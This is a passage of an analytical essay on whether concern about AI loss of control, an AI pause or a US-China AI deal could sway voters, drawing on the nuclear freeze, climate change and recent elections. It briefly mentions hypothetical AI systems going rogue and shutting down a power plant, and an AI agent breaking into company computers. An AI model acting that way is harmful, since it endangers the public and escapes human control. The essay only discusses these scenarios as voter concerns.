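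Nuclear weapons are a counterexample, since the 1983 television film *The Day After* alarmed many Americans about a war that had never happened. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that people had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many remembered the bombing of cities in the Second World War. If they are right, a serious AI accident could make the danger of losing control just as easy to imagine.

### Evidence against the argument for concrete harms

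The maxdiff method ranks messages against each other, so one has to come last even if all of them are persuasive. The test also asked people which messages they found compelling, not whom they would vote for. Three messages are a small sample for a whole theme. A single message about an AI therapist lowered the average for mental health, and different messages about existential risk might have scored higher or lower.

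The winning theme may not win votes either. In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people cared a lot about jobs but rarely connected the risk to their own job with political action. Many thought it was up to them to retrain. That is a serious drawback for a presidential candidate, although other evidence suggests that people do want the government to act. In Blue Rose Research's March 2026 surveys of 6,594 people, 79% were concerned that the government had no plan to protect workers from AI, and 56% that they or a relative would lose a job to AI within a year. More people worried about the country than about their own household, which does not fit well with the idea that a danger has to be personal to worry people.

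Other surveys show about as much concern over losing control of AI as over jobs. Trippenbach and colleagues cite polls in which around 60% worry about loss of control, and in their own June 2025 survey of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland, 57% worried about AI's effect on jobs. In the AP-NORC poll that Labow reports, keeping AI under human control rated about as highly as protecting workers. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 84% agreed that the risk of losing control is serious and that Congress should address it. None of these surveys asked people to choose between the two concerns, so the results don't show that loss of control would be a more effective campaign theme than jobs.

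Toscano and Stone asked voters when AI companies should face major fines or penalties. Seventy per cent wanted them if an AI system persuaded a depressed teenager to commit suicide, and 69% wanted them if a system went rogue and shut down a power plant. Only 43% wanted them for incorrect help with schoolwork, so voters were not just approving every penalty. They treated the rogue system as seriously as the suicide, at least when the question described a specific event.

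This suggests that Trippenbach and colleagues are right about extinction but that their conclusion may not apply to every warning about losing control. In *Voters are surprisingly open to talking about AI risk*, a canvasser similarly reported that voters would discuss losing control of AI but were put off by talk of everyone dying soon. Warnings about weapons of mass destruction, which could also kill millions, did better than warnings about extinction in the message test, especially among Trump's voters and the oldest respondents.

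The message test also took place almost a year before Jacob Coxon's resignation and the warnings from AI executives. Some politicians now think the subject can win votes. Transformer's *Do voters care about existential AI risks* describes an unusually detailed AI agenda from Mallory McMorrow, a Democratic Senate candidate in Michigan.

A presidential candidate could warn about a rogue AI system endangering a power plant without mentioning human extinction. But voters who respond to that warning may only want safer power plants and heavy fines, and a rival could offer both without slowing AI development.

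## What older issues show about single-issue and long-range voting

AI existential risk had not yet entered presidential campaigns when Americans last chose a president, in 2024, so evidence about how they vote on distant dangers has to come from older ones, especially nuclear war and climate change.

### The nuclear freeze

The closest precedent is the campaign for a nuclear freeze. In 1980 Randall Forsberg, an American defence researcher, proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, building and deploying nuclear weapons, with each side able to check on the other. About a million people demonstrated in New York in June 1982, and around seven in ten Americans told pollsters they favoured the idea. Ten states held referendums on it that autumn, and nine approved it.

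In 1984 Walter Mondale, the Democratic nominee for president, supported a nuclear freeze. Ronald Reagan opposed one because he thought it would lock in a Soviet advantage. Reagan won 59% of the vote and 49 of 50 states, including all nine that had approved the freeze.

Many people must have voted for the freeze in 1982 and for Reagan in 1984. These votes were consistent because a referendum covers one issue, whereas anyone who chose Mondale because of the freeze also had to accept his promise to raise taxes, at a time when the economy was growing fast under Reagan. Mondale lost by 18 points, but the freeze may still have won him some votes, and without it he might have lost by 19 or 20.

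Reagan also gave worried voters less reason to leave him. He declared in January 1984 that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", and in September he received the Soviet foreign minister at the White House. People took opposing sides on the freeze (a position issue), but nearly everyone wanted to avoid nuclear war (a valence issue), so Reagan could appeal to voters on that goal without supporting a freeze. An opponent of an AI pause could similarly promise strict testing and an off switch.

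Support for the freeze depended on the Soviets keeping to it. Most people turned against the idea when pollsters described a freeze that the Soviets could violate undetected. Proposing to disarm alone was politically riskier. In 1983 Britain's Labour Party promised a non-nuclear defence policy whether or not the Soviet Union disarmed, and won 28% of the vote, its lowest share since 1918. Nuclear policy was not the only cause, since Labour had recently split and the Conservative prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, had won the Falklands War the year before. But most Britons told pollsters they opposed unilateral nuclear disarmament, and a candidate who proposed an AI pause without China would face a similar objection.

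Even in a primary, the nuclear freeze did little for Alan Cranston, the candidate who cared about it most. Cranston, a California senator, made it the centre of his campaign for the 1984 Democratic nomination, but he did badly in the first contests and withdrew. Most of his rivals also supported a freeze, so Democrats who wanted one had no particular reason to choose him. A Democrat who runs mainly on the danger of AI in 2028 could have the same trouble if the other candidates adopt the message.

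In some ways AI is a harder issue to campaign on than nuclear weapons were. Hardly anyone in 1984 doubted that a hydrogen bomb could destroy a city, but many people doubt that AI could escape human control. A nuclear freeze would have taken nothing away from most voters, while a pause in AI development would hold back products people use and an industry many have invested in. On the other hand, by 1984 Americans had lived with nuclear weapons for nearly 40 years and had got used to them. AI is changing so quickly that fear of it could grow considerably between one election and the next.

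### Foreign policy as a reason to vote

John Aldrich, John Sullivan and Eugene Borgida argued in *Foreign Affairs and Issue Voting* (1989) that foreign policy affected votes more than political scientists had long believed. They asked why presidential candidates would spend so much time on the subject if voters ignored it. The earlier view was that foreign policy had little effect on votes because most people knew little about it.

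They answered that foreign policy can affect how people vote if people have opinions on it that come easily to mind and see a clear difference between the candidates. In surveys from the 1980 and 1984 elections, they found that voters met these conditions. Opinions on issues such as defence spending and relations with the Soviet Union predicted the vote about as well as opinions on domestic policy did. The researchers concluded that foreign policy had mattered less in earlier elections when the candidates sounded alike. That may be why RePass found almost no connection between people's views on foreign aid and the party they preferred.

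These results suggest that voters in 1984 did pay attention to the arms race and that many preferred Reagan's approach, although the results don't isolate the freeze from other issues.

The main objection is that voters may take their policy views from the candidate they already support. Gabriel Lenz, in *Follow the Leader?* (2012), examined surveys that had interviewed the same people several times during campaigns. When voters learned where the candidates stood, they mostly adopted their preferred candidate's position and seldom changed candidate. If that was also true in 1984, some Reagan supporters favoured a military build-up because Reagan did. Lenz did find that judgments of performance, such as how well a president had managed the economy, could change votes. By that logic, a president whom voters blamed for an AI accident would lose more support than one who took an unpopular position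 on AI.

Experiments can isolate the effect of a candidate's position because the researcher decides what position each candidate holds. Michael Tomz, Jessica Weeks and Keren Yarhi-Milo ran candidate-choice experiments in the United States and Israel for *Public Opinion and Decisions About Military Force in Democracies* (2020). Security policy influenced people's choices about as much as economic and religious policy did, and far more than a candidate's gender, race or experience. The researchers also described a crisis to members of the Israeli parliament, telling some that the public wanted military action and others that it didn't. Members were more willing to use force when told the public favoured it, and they expected serious political damage if they defied public opinion.

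War is more vivid to voters than most foreign policy, though, particularly in Israel, where most families have someone who has served in the army. An AI agreement with China would involve inspections and computing limits, technical details that few voters would follow. But they could easily notice if only one presidential candidate wanted an agreement. The letter from the 17 Democratic senators suggests that the parties might differ in that way in 2028, but a Republican president who signed a deal with Xi would remove the difference.

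### Climate change

Climate change has featured in enough presidential elections for researchers to estimate its effect on the results. Like AI risk, it is mostly a future threat, and few people rank it as their top concern. *Putting climate on the ballot* (Burgess, 2024) reports that in Gallup's 2023 and 2024 surveys, fewer than 5% of Americans called it the country's most important problem.

Matthew Burgess, an environmental economist, and several colleagues nevertheless concluded that climate change opinion probably lost the Republicans the 2020 election. Their report, *Climate change opinion and recent presidential elections* (2024), uses surveys in which thousands of voters gave their views on 22 issues and said whom they voted for as president. In 2020, 67% rated climate change somewhat or very important, and 77% of those people backed Joe Biden. In 2016, 62% rated it important, and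 69% of them backed Hillary Clinton.

Those percentages alone are weak evidence that climate opinion affects votes, because Democrats are already more likely to worry about the climate. The researchers therefore used two statistical models to estimate how much climate opinion helped predict a person's vote when demographics and opinions on other issues were held constant. They then calculated how the 2020 vote would have changed if people's preferences between the parties' climate policies had been different. They estimated that climate opinion could have moved the national margin towards Biden by 3 points or more.

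A 3-point shift in the margin needs only 15 of every 1,000 voters to switch sides. Biden won Georgia by about 0.2% of the votes cast and Wisconsin by 0.6%. In a model of the Electoral College, a 3-point shift was enough to change who won.

Burgess offers some guesses about how an issue so low on people's lists could do this. A candidate who denies that the climate is changing may strike moderate voters as generally untrustworthy. Some people may also connect the climate with things they care about more, such as health or the economy. A presidential candidate who dismissed the dangers of AI might put off moderates in the same way. However, Burgess's argument relies on the very strong evidence for climate change, and a voter who considers AI catastrophe speculative would have no reason to distrust a politician who agreed.

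Climate opinion may also predict votes largely because it reflects party loyalty. Suppose a woman votes Democratic because her parents did, and worries about the climate because Democratic politicians talk about it. Her climate opinion didn't cause her vote, but a statistical model could attribute the vote to it because the two match. Including other issues in the model reduces this error, but climate change divides the parties so sharply that opinions on it may indicate party loyalty better than opinions on most other issues do.

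The report's defenders can point to voters whose choices are explained less well by party. Views on climate predicted votes especially well among independents, and a quarter of Republicans who considered climate change very important voted for Biden, according to UC Santa Barbara, where one of the researchers was a doctoral student. But those Republicans were probably moderate on other issues too, and some must have voted against Trump for reasons the surveys missed. In Guided Civic Revival's *Climate change did not cost Democrats the 2024 election*, Burgess later acknowledged that nobody can estimate the size of the effect precisely, but maintained that it helped the Democrats in both elections. It is believable that the effect favored the Democrats, but the 3 points are better read as a possible size for it than as a measurement.

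Bombardini, Finan and colleagues (2025), in *Climate Politics in the United States*, avoided part of the problem by using the weather, which doesn't depend on anyone's party. They compared small neighbourhoods within the same congressional district between 2000 and 2020, so the voters had the same candidates to choose from. About eight more days with temperatures far above the historical average for the date raised the Democratic margin by 0.90 points. The effects were larger in elections to the Texas Railroad Commission, which regulates oil and gas. This suggests that voters were thinking about the environment and not just punishing whoever was in power.

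The same study found less support for Democrats where climate policy threatened people's work. Their margin was 0.62 points lower in neighbourhoods where the share of jobs in high-carbon industries was 1.75 percentage points higher. An AI slowdown could similarly lose votes in places that depend on the AI industry, even if it was popular nationally.

Outside the United States, the evidence is mixed. Bombardini and colleagues cite one study of German floods that found no effect on support for the Green Party, and another that found extreme weather increased Green voting in Europe. In Canada, Mildenberger and De Roche surveyed 1,099 voters after British Columbia's October 2024 provincial election for *Climate Change and the BC Election* (2025). They found little evidence that climate policy decided the result, although supporting climate action could win a party votes without provoking a backlash.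 Even the average Conservative voter wanted the government to keep the carbon tax on large polluters.

Americans had an unusually clear choice on climate in the 2024 presidential election. In a Yale survey the previous November, 57% of voters said they would prefer a candidate who supported action on global warming, but Trump, who had called climate change a hoax, won. Burgess argues that the issue still helped the Democrats and that they lost for other reasons, including immigration. As with Mondale, the result alone doesn't show whether the position helped a little or not at all.

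Burgess also distinguishes support for a goal from support for specific measures. Most Americans want the government to address climate change, but most do not want it to ban fracking, a method of extracting oil and gas, or phase out petrol cars. Americans' answers about AI follow much the same pattern, since nearly all support human control but fewer support a ban.

AI differs from climate change mainly in what voters can experience. People can feel a heatwave and connect it, rightly or wrongly, with what politicians have said. Nobody has lived through a small version of humanity losing control to AI. The closest equivalent is an AI agent breaking into a company's computers, which affects few people directly. An incident that cut off power to a city might make voters more concerned about AI, as a hot summer does with the climate, but it would also give politicians of both parties a reason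 to promise action.

### Preventing disasters and cleaning up after them

If a president slowed AI and prevented a catastrophe, the public would see nothing happen. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) examines whether voters reward this kind of achievement. It compares presidential election results from 1988 to 2004 in about 3,100 counties with federal spending there over the preceding three years on natural disaster relief and on preparedness.

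They compared each county with itself in other elections and allowed for the national swing each year, so a county that always votes Republican, or a year when the president is unpopular everywhere, doesn't distort the comparison. Where relief rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000 of relief. Spending on preparation won no detectable votes, even though each dollar saved about $15 in later damage.

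Healy and Malhotra tested several explanations for why voters reward disaster relief but not preparation. Voters ignored even projects that began and ended within a single term, which counts against the idea that they don't know which president deserves credit for, say, a flood barrier. Relief in the final year before an election had about the same effect as relief over three years, which counts against the idea that they remember only recent events. The explanation with the most support was that people reward money paid to them personally. Relief won votes when it went to individuals, such as farmers who had lost their crops, but not when it went to local governments for clearing debris. Hardly any spending on preparation goes to individuals, and an AI slowdown wouldn't involve payments to them either.

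The amount spent may also matter. In the three years before each election, the government spent about $1 to $4 per person on preparation, compared with $68 on relief before the 2004 election. Few people could have noticed a few dollars' worth of flood protection, whether or not they supported it.

*The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) argues that voters want prevention but rarely hear about it. In a 2021 survey of 2,932 adults, 69% would put prevention before relief and 20% would do the reverse. Even most Republicans and most people with little trust in government would put prevention first. Respondents then judged imaginary governors seeking re-election, some of whom had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for prevention or relief. Spending more on prevention helped a governor 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief. It raised the share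 who would "definitely" vote for the governor by 9.9 points, compared with 1.5 for relief.

The preference for prevention held up reasonably well when respondents read arguments against it. They read reasons to favour prevention and reasons to favour relief, in random order. On a scale from 0 to 1, support for putting prevention first averaged 0.80 among people who had read only the reasons for it, and 0.72 among those who had first read the case for relief. America's New Majority Project found a larger drop in support for AI limits after it raised the threat from China, so opinion on AI may be less settled.

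But these governors were still invented, with no party and no opponent, and respondents were all told what they had done. Gilens and colleagues looked for confirmation in real elections. Between 1990 and 2022, state legislatures put 11 measures solely about disaster preparation on general election ballots. Voters approved nine of them, or 82%, compared with 75% of all measures that legislatures put on those ballots. With only 11 measures, that difference amounts to less than one referendum. Voters will pay for prevention when asked about it directly, just as they would vote for a nuclear freeze when asked about that alone.

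The two studies are compatible, since people can approve of prevention and still not notice it when they choose a president. This is fairly good news for a candidate who promises to slow AI, and less good for an incumbent who has done so. The promise would be hard to miss, because AI companies would fight it and journalists would cover the fight. But after four years without a catastrophe, voters could not tell whether the president had prevented one or there had never been any danger, and opponents could point to the growth the country had given up.

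A disaster can make prevention popular for a time. Experts had warned for years that levees in California's Central Valley might fail, but voters approved $4.1 billion for flood control only in 2006, the year after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans. In late 2006, 30% of New Orleans residents named repairs to the levees, pumps and floodwalls as one of the top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of voters there named flood protection as their top concern. The later question asked for one concern instead of two, which explains part of the drop but surely not most of it. If concern about AI faded as quickly, even a serious accident in early 2027 might lose much of its influence on voters by the presidential election of November 2028.

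Healy and Malhotra mention airport security after the 11 September 2001 attacks as an exception, because governments spent heavily on it and every passenger could see the result. AI safety rules might win more credit if they were as visible, for example if an inspector had to publicly approve each new model.

### Small groups that vote on one issue

In December 2012 a gunman killed 20 children and six staff members at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. Polls found that 90% of Americans wanted to extend background checks on gun buyers, but the Senate failed to pass the measure the following April. *The Tyranny of the Single Minded* (Bouton, Conconi and colleagues, 2019) explains how a minority of 10% could prevail.

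Their explanation starts from the fact that a voter has only one vote to judge a politician on every issue. Someone who favours background checks but cares more about taxes will vote on taxes, so a politician can ignore that person's opinion on guns without losing their vote. But a politician can lose the vote of someone who votes on guns alone by ignoring their opinion.

In a hypothetical state with 1,000 voters, 900 want background checks and 100 oppose them, but only 10 of the 900 would decide their vote on this issue, compared with 50 of the 100. A senator who supports the checks against a challenger who opposes them wins the 10 and loses the 50. If the two swapped positions, the senator would win the 50 and lose the 10, so the senator gets 40 more votes by siding with the smaller group.

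Bouton and colleagues assume that politicians want to stay in office but also have their own views. If the two conflict, a politician may follow those views early in a term and the intense minority when the election is near. US senators are a good test of this because their six-year terms end at different times. The researchers could compare senators facing election soon with senators years away from it on the same vote, and could also follow the same senator over time.

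| Issue | Stronger single-issue group | Who changed as an election approached | Size of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guns | Opponents of gun control | Democrats | 7.0 to 8.5 points more likely to vote for gun rights |
| Environment | Supporters of regulation | Republicans | 1.7 to 2.2 points more likely to vote for regulation |
| Abortion | Neither | Neither party | No detectable change |

Tom Harkin, a Democrat from Iowa, cast 11 votes on guns during the period and voted for gun rights only once, in 2008, when he was about to face re-election. Senators who were retiring or held very safe seats did not change their votes as the election approached, which supports the idea that other senators changed theirs because they feared losing.

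The size of the minority also mattered. Democrats changed their votes on guns mainly in states with a moderate number of gun-magazine subscribers. Throughout the term, senators could ignore gun enthusiasts if their state had few of them, but even Democrats had to vote with them if it had very many.

An issue can influence votes without ranking high in polls. In Gallup's surveys from 2017, less than 2% of Americans called guns the country's most important problem, less than 3% the environment and less than 0.5% abortion. The 1% or 2% who named AI in the polls of 2026 could therefore be enough to matter. Their influence depends on whether they would abandon a candidate over AI and whether they want the same thing. Gun-rights supporters belong to large organisations that tell them how each politician has voted, and they know exactly what they want to stop, whereas the people who name AI as their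 top issue have no common aim.

Of the three issues, the environment looks most like AI. Many voters dislike environmental rules, but they tend to dislike regulation in general and don't organise against environmental rules in particular. Many people are also sceptical of slowing AI, but probably few of them would choose a president for that reason. Organised voters who wanted a slowdown might therefore face no equally determined opposition. But the environmental movement had decades to build its membership, and it produced a change of only about 2 points among Republican senators, who still opposed the regulations on most votes.

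Bouton and colleagues measured how senators voted, not citizens, so their results are indirect evidence that there are enough single-issue voters to worry politicians. They also chose issues on which lobbyists and donors spend relatively little. Money could have more influence on AI policy, in which some of the world's richest companies have a stake.

A single-issue group could have great influence in a presidential election if its members lived in a close state such as Wisconsin or Georgia, but almost none if they lived in California, which Democrats win easily. The evidence on retiring senators also suggests that the group would have more influence over a president seeking a second term than over one who cannot run again.

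## Elections of presidents and prime ministers from 2020 to 2026

A determined group of voters can influence the choice of a national leader only if some candidate offers what they want. In the American presidential elections of 2020 and 2024, neither party's nominee campaigned for an AI slowdown or for an agreement with China on AI. Elections in other countries come closer to testing voters' support for one of these positions, and a few show the conditions under which foreign relations can decide an election.

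### Automation and China in 2020

Andrew Yang, an entrepreneur who had never held elected office, ran for the 2020 Democratic nomination warning that machines would take people's jobs. His main proposal was to pay every American adult $1,000 a month. VentureBeat called his campaign the only "AI-first" presidential campaign in American history and noted that he had outlasted most of the other candidates. He withdrew in February 2020 after winning about 3% of the vote in the New Hampshire primary.

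According to Axios' *Automation is 2020's least understood issue* (2019), the candidates in the 2020 Democratic presidential primary disagreed about automation, although trade and China got far more attention. Few voters chose Andrew Yang, the candidate most concerned about automation, which is mild evidence that the issue decided few votes at the time. But Yang was also inexperienced, and some voters who shared his worry may have disliked the monthly payments he proposed. His campaign was about jobs, so it didn't show how voters respond to warnings about extinction.

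In the 2020 US general election, Donald Trump and Joe Biden each accused the other of weakness towards China. Trump had signed a trade deal with Beijing in January and praised Xi Jinping's handling of the coronavirus, but he later blamed China for the pandemic and warned that China would own the United States if Biden won. Biden replied in advertisements that Trump had trusted Xi and left Americans unprotected. Biden said he would work with China on climate change but didn't make cooperation a theme of his campaign.

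The 2020 exit poll can't show how much any of this mattered, because voters could choose only among the economy, racial inequality, the pandemic, crime and health care. Someone who voted out of anger at China over the virus would probably have picked the pandemic.

### What Trump and Harris offered in 2024

The parties differed on AI in 2024, though few voters are likely to have noticed. In October 2023 Biden had signed an executive order on AI. Among other things, it required companies to keep the government informed about their development of the most powerful AI systems, according to Scientific American's *How the Next President Will Determine the Future of AI* (2024). Trump told a rally in Iowa that December that he would cancel the order on his first day in office. In the same sentence he promised to stop people using AI to censor Americans' speech, The Washington Times (2024) reported.

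In July 2024 the Republican Party (2024) pledged in its platform: "We will repeal Joe Biden's dangerous Executive Order that hinders AI Innovation". The pledge appeared in a chapter on the economy, between passages on cryptocurrency and space, and was not among the 20 promises that opened the document. The party also complained that the order imposed left-wing ideas on AI. It promised to revoke China's favourable trade status, phase out imports of essential goods from China and keep out Chinese cars.

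TIME reported that the pledge worried some AI experts. But the order also dealt with civil rights, privacy and national security, so voters could object to its repeal without fearing that AI would escape human control.

Kamala Harris, who replaced Biden as the Democratic nominee that summer, had talked about AI's risks more than Trump had. In a speech in November 2023, she argued that deepfakes (realistic fakes made with AI) and disinformation were existential for the people they targeted, using the word to cover much more than human extinction. Trump called AI "maybe the most dangerous thing out there" in a television interview, even though he intended to repeal the main federal rules on it. Either candidate's record could have both reassured and worried a voter who feared AI, and neither candidate proposed a slowdown.

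A voter concerned about these issues would have learned little from the 2024 US presidential debates. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, complained that the moderators asked Biden and Trump nothing about AI in June. On 10 September, Harris became the first candidate to mention AI in a general-election presidential debate. According to the Center's *Presidential Candidates Disappointingly Quiet on AI* (2024), that was the only mention of AI, and she made it while saying she wanted the United States to stay ahead of China.

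China itself got little more time. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Trump-Harris Debate Ignored Asia/China, and That's Bad News* (2024) criticised both candidates for barely discussing US-China relations beyond tariffs and computer chips. As in 2020, each candidate tried to look tougher on China than the other. In Rev's transcript, *Harris vs Trump Presidential Debate*, Trump boasts that his tariffs took in billions of dollars from China. Harris accuses him of allowing sales of American chips that helped China modernise its military, and of thanking Xi during the pandemic.

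Neither mentioned that American and Chinese officials had met in Geneva that May to discuss the risks of AI. Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but they did so eleven days after the election, too late to influence the vote.

Many voters encountered AI in the campaign mainly through fakes. GZERO Media's *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms* (2026) mentions false images of Taylor Swift supporting Trump and automated calls that imitated Biden's voice to tell people not to vote. In July 2024, Fortune (2024) judged that AI was widely discussed but not yet a top concern for voters.

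### The reasons American voters gave in 2024

Three surveys asked Americans what mattered to their choice of president in 2024. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs (2024) surveyed 2,106 adults in early summer, before Biden withdrew. *How Do Americans Feel About the Election and Foreign Policy?* (Shell, 2024) reports a survey of 1,983 registered voters for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, around the start of September. The third survey was the November exit poll, reported in ABC News' *National Exit Poll*.

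| Survey | What people did | Top answer | Closest item to China policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago Council on Global Affairs | Said how big a role each issue would play | Protecting democracy, 59% "a great deal" | Russia-Ukraine war, 19% |
| Shell | Rated each issue's importance to their vote | Economy, 76% "very important" | Relations with China, 28% |
| ABC News | Picked one of five issues | State of democracy, 34% | Foreign policy, 4% |

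None of them included AI as an answer option, and only Shell's included China. Shell's 28% comes from respondents rating China on its own rather than ranking it against other issues. In the Chicago Council's survey, 48% considered China's territorial ambitions a critical threat to the country, but the Council didn't ask whether that would affect their vote.

Shell looked closely at the roughly 12% of registered voters who had not settled on Trump or Harris. Only 22% of this group, or fewer than 3% of all registered voters, considered relations with China very important. The undecided preferred Trump to Harris on China by 30% to 10%, but most had no confidence in either. Trump had promised confrontation over trade, so his lead is not evidence that these voters wanted a candidate who would cooperate with China.

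The exit poll's foreign policy category, which 4% of voters put first, also covered Ukraine, Gaza and every other foreign matter. Those voters favoured Trump by 56% to 39%. Even if all of them had voted on foreign policy alone, they would have added only about 0.7 points to his national margin (4% of a 17-point lead). By the same calculation, voters who put the economy first added about 20 points to Trump's side, and those who put democracy first added about 21 to Harris's.

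The September debate also came late. Four in five voters told exit pollsters that they had decided before that month, so even a much fuller discussion of AI would have reached many people whose minds were already made up.

Widespread fear of AI might not help either side, judging by the exit poll's answers on democracy. In that poll, 73% of voters thought American democracy was under threat, and they split almost evenly, with 48% for Harris and 50% for Trump. Harris had a huge lead only among the smaller group who named democracy as their top issue. Many Trump voters presumably had a different threat in mind than Harris voters did. Fear of AI could divide voters in the same way, between those who worry about losing control of it and those who worry about China getting it first.

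Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025 and within days signed another directing officials to review everything done under it, according to Fortune (2025). He had promised to revoke the order, but there is no sign that many people voted for him for that reason. The likely candidates for 2028 already differ more clearly on AI, Stokel-Walker reports, so voters may have more of a choice in that election.

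### Where votes moved, and why

No published study appears to have found that a presidential candidate's stance on AI existential risk or US-China cooperation affected how people voted. The closest research compares places instead of candidates.

Trump's first-term trade war with China gives the best evidence on how voters respond to a confrontational policy. *Help for the Heartland?* (Autor, Beck and colleagues, 2024) compares parts of the United States by how much tariffs protected their industries. Residents of the more protected areas became more likely to vote for Trump in 2020 and less likely to call themselves Democrats. Retaliatory tariffs, which hurt farming areas in particular, weakened that support only modestly.

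An updated version, *Help for the Heartland?* (2026), found no increase in employment or earnings in tariff-protected areas even by 2023. Voters may have rewarded Trump for taking their side, regardless of the results. If so, a candidate who proposed an AI agreement with China could lose votes for seeming to side with China, even if the agreement made Americans safer.

But comparing places cannot show whether the trade war helped Trump nationally. Suppose it raised his share by 1 point in protected areas and cut it by 1 point everywhere else. The gap would be 2 points, the same as if the trade war had raised his share by 3 points in protected areas and by 1 point elsewhere. The study also measured a policy already in force, which people could feel at work, while a promise to negotiate with Xi would offer them nothing as tangible before the election.

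Studies of automation and AI have the same limitation. Counties with more jobs at risk from automation voted for Trump at higher rates than for Biden in 2020, according to Fox Business' *Counties with jobs at risk from automation voted at higher rates*. But Trump had not campaigned on automation, and the report noted that Biden did better among more educated voters and in places where the economy was doing well.

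AI hiring seems to have helped the Democrats. *The Electoral Consequences of AI Adoption* (Antoniades, Balcazar and colleagues, 2025) found that they gained in the presidential elections of 2020 and 2024 where demand for workers with AI skills was stronger. It attributes this to improved local economies, which moved some voters to the left, and to changes in the make-up of the local population. Brookings cites other research showing that Democrats are more likely to use AI and to work in jobs exposed to it. All of this could happen even if voters didn't know or care what the candidates thought about AI.

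### Britain in 2024

Rishi Sunak, Britain's prime minister until the general election of July 2024, had taken up both causes. In November 2023 he hosted the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park. He invited China over the objections of some in his Conservative Party, including his predecessor Liz Truss, and China and the United States both signed the summit's declaration on the risks of advanced AI.

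LBC's *Labour vows to force firms developing powerful AI to meet requirements* (2023) reported that Sunak considered the risks of AI a global priority but would not "rush" to regulate it. The opposition Labour Party promised to go further by requiring companies to notify the government before training models above a certain level of capability, and to run safety tests under independent oversight. Labour's manifesto then promised "binding regulation" on the "handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", according to The Independent.

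So Britons could choose between two parties that took AI safety seriously but disagreed about whether it needed new laws. Labour did not emphasize this difference. Verdict pointed out that technology was not among the party's five main "missions". The law firm Mishcon de Reya compared the parties' AI policies, but it was writing for businesses that build or use AI, which had much more reason than most voters to study them. Labour also promised to make data centers easier to build, Transformer noted, so its programme was hardly hostile to the industry.

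Labour won 411 of the 650 seats. Shortly before the vote, YouGov asked Labour supporters their main reason for voting for the party. 48% said they wanted to get the Conservatives out, while only 5% said they agreed with Labour's policies. If so few were voting for the party's policies as a whole, very few must have been voting for its AI policy. Voters' leading concerns were the cost of living, the health service and immigration. Pollsters' standard lists of issues did not include AI, so polls could have missed a small effect, but nothing suggests a large one.

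### Reading a leader's defeat

Sunak's defeat does not show that voters punish leaders who worry about AI and talk to China. He had done both, and his party then had the worst result in its history. But Labour, which won, had promised stricter AI rules, so people who switched to it from the Conservatives are very unlikely to have wanted less caution. The Conservatives had also been in power for 14 years, through high inflation, long waits for hospital treatment and two forced changes of prime minister in 2022. Their share of the vote fell from 44% to 24%, and a gain or loss of half a point from Sunak's interest in AI would be undetectable in a fall that large.

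The American result four months later seems to point the other way. Harris, whose party had the stricter AI policy, lost to Trump, who had promised to scrap it. If both results were verdicts on AI, British voters would have wanted tighter rules and American voters looser ones, even though majorities in American polls favoured regulation. Discontent with the party in power, above all over prices, explains both results more simply. In the American exit poll, 59% disapproved of Biden's performance and 68% considered the economy not so good or poor. The same poll showed that Trump also did well as the candidate of change (Melamede, 2024, *More voters saw Trump as the candidate of change*).

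Candidates differ on dozens of issues and in age, experience and character, so it is hard to tell from an election result how much AI mattered to voters. It would be as hard if a candidate who wanted to slow AI won by a landslide as if that candidate lost.

### When foreign relations do decide a vote

In Canada's general election of April 2025, relations with the United States probably changed who became prime minister. The governing Liberals had trailed the Conservatives by more than 20 points in polls in early January. Then Trump threatened heavy tariffs and repeatedly suggested that Canada should become the 51st state. The Liberals, under their new leader Mark Carney, won about 44% of the vote to the Conservatives' 41%.

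The Liberals also benefited because Justin Trudeau, an unpopular prime minister, had stepped down and Carney had dropped an unpopular carbon tax. But Trump's threat made Carney's experience as a central banker look more valuable, and it drew many supporters of the smaller New Democratic Party to the Liberals. Both main parties opposed annexation, so the main question was who would handle Trump better, a valence issue. After a serious AI accident, voters could similarly ask who would best handle the next one. Without such an accident, voters are unlikely to care as much about AI as Canadians did about a threat to their jobs and their country's independence.

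A position issue, relations with China, mattered more in Taiwan's presidential election of January 2024. China claims the island and has not ruled out taking it by force. Lai Ching-te, whose party Beijing regards as separatist, won with 40% of the vote. The other 60% went to two candidates who wanted to reopen dialogue with Beijing, though many of their supporters were more concerned about wages and housing. If the opposition had united behind one candidate, Lai might well have lost. A candidate who favoured more dialogue was therefore electable even where war with China was possible, but the result also depended on how many such candidates ran.

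South Korea's presidential election in June 2025 shows how a domestic crisis can overshadow China as a voting issue. Lee Jae-myung won with 49.4% of the vote, against 41.2% for the conservative Kim Moon-soo (Pacheco Pardo, 2025). OPB's *Liberal opposition candidate Lee Jae-myung elected South Korea's new president* (2025) reported that critics had accused Lee of leaning towards China and away from the United States, but that he stressed the American alliance as the foundation of the country's foreign policy. His support for the alliance narrowed the difference between the candidates. *South Koreans Elect Lee Jae-myung as President* (Pietrewicz, 2025) attributes the result to a desire for change after the previous president, Yoon Suk Yeol, tried to impose martial law and was removed from office.

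Party hostility made any single policy even less likely to decide votes. Yoo Sung-jin, a politics professor quoted in Michigan Public's *Months after a martial law crisis, South Koreans vote for a new* (2025), described South Koreans as hating the other side whatever its policies. Lee and Kim both promised large investments in AI, so voters who wanted a slowdown had no major candidate to support.

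### Japan and Britain in 2026

In February 2026, Team Mirai ("future"), a party founded by the AI engineer Takahiro Anno, won 6.9% of the vote in Japan's general election. It was nine months old and took 11 seats in the lower house, Asia Times (2026) reported. The party is enthusiastic about technology and wants to use it to make political donations and complicated bills easier to follow. Other parties wanted to suspend the consumption tax on food, but Team Mirai wanted to keep it. Analysts credited much of its success to this position, according to The Star's *The AI Evangelists on a mission to shake up Japan* (2026).

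Japan fills some of its parliamentary seats in proportion to each party's votes, so a party campaigning to slow AI could enter parliament with a few per cent of the vote and bargain with larger parties. A party with the same share spread across the United States would win no presidential electors, although it could take votes from the major candidate closest to its views.

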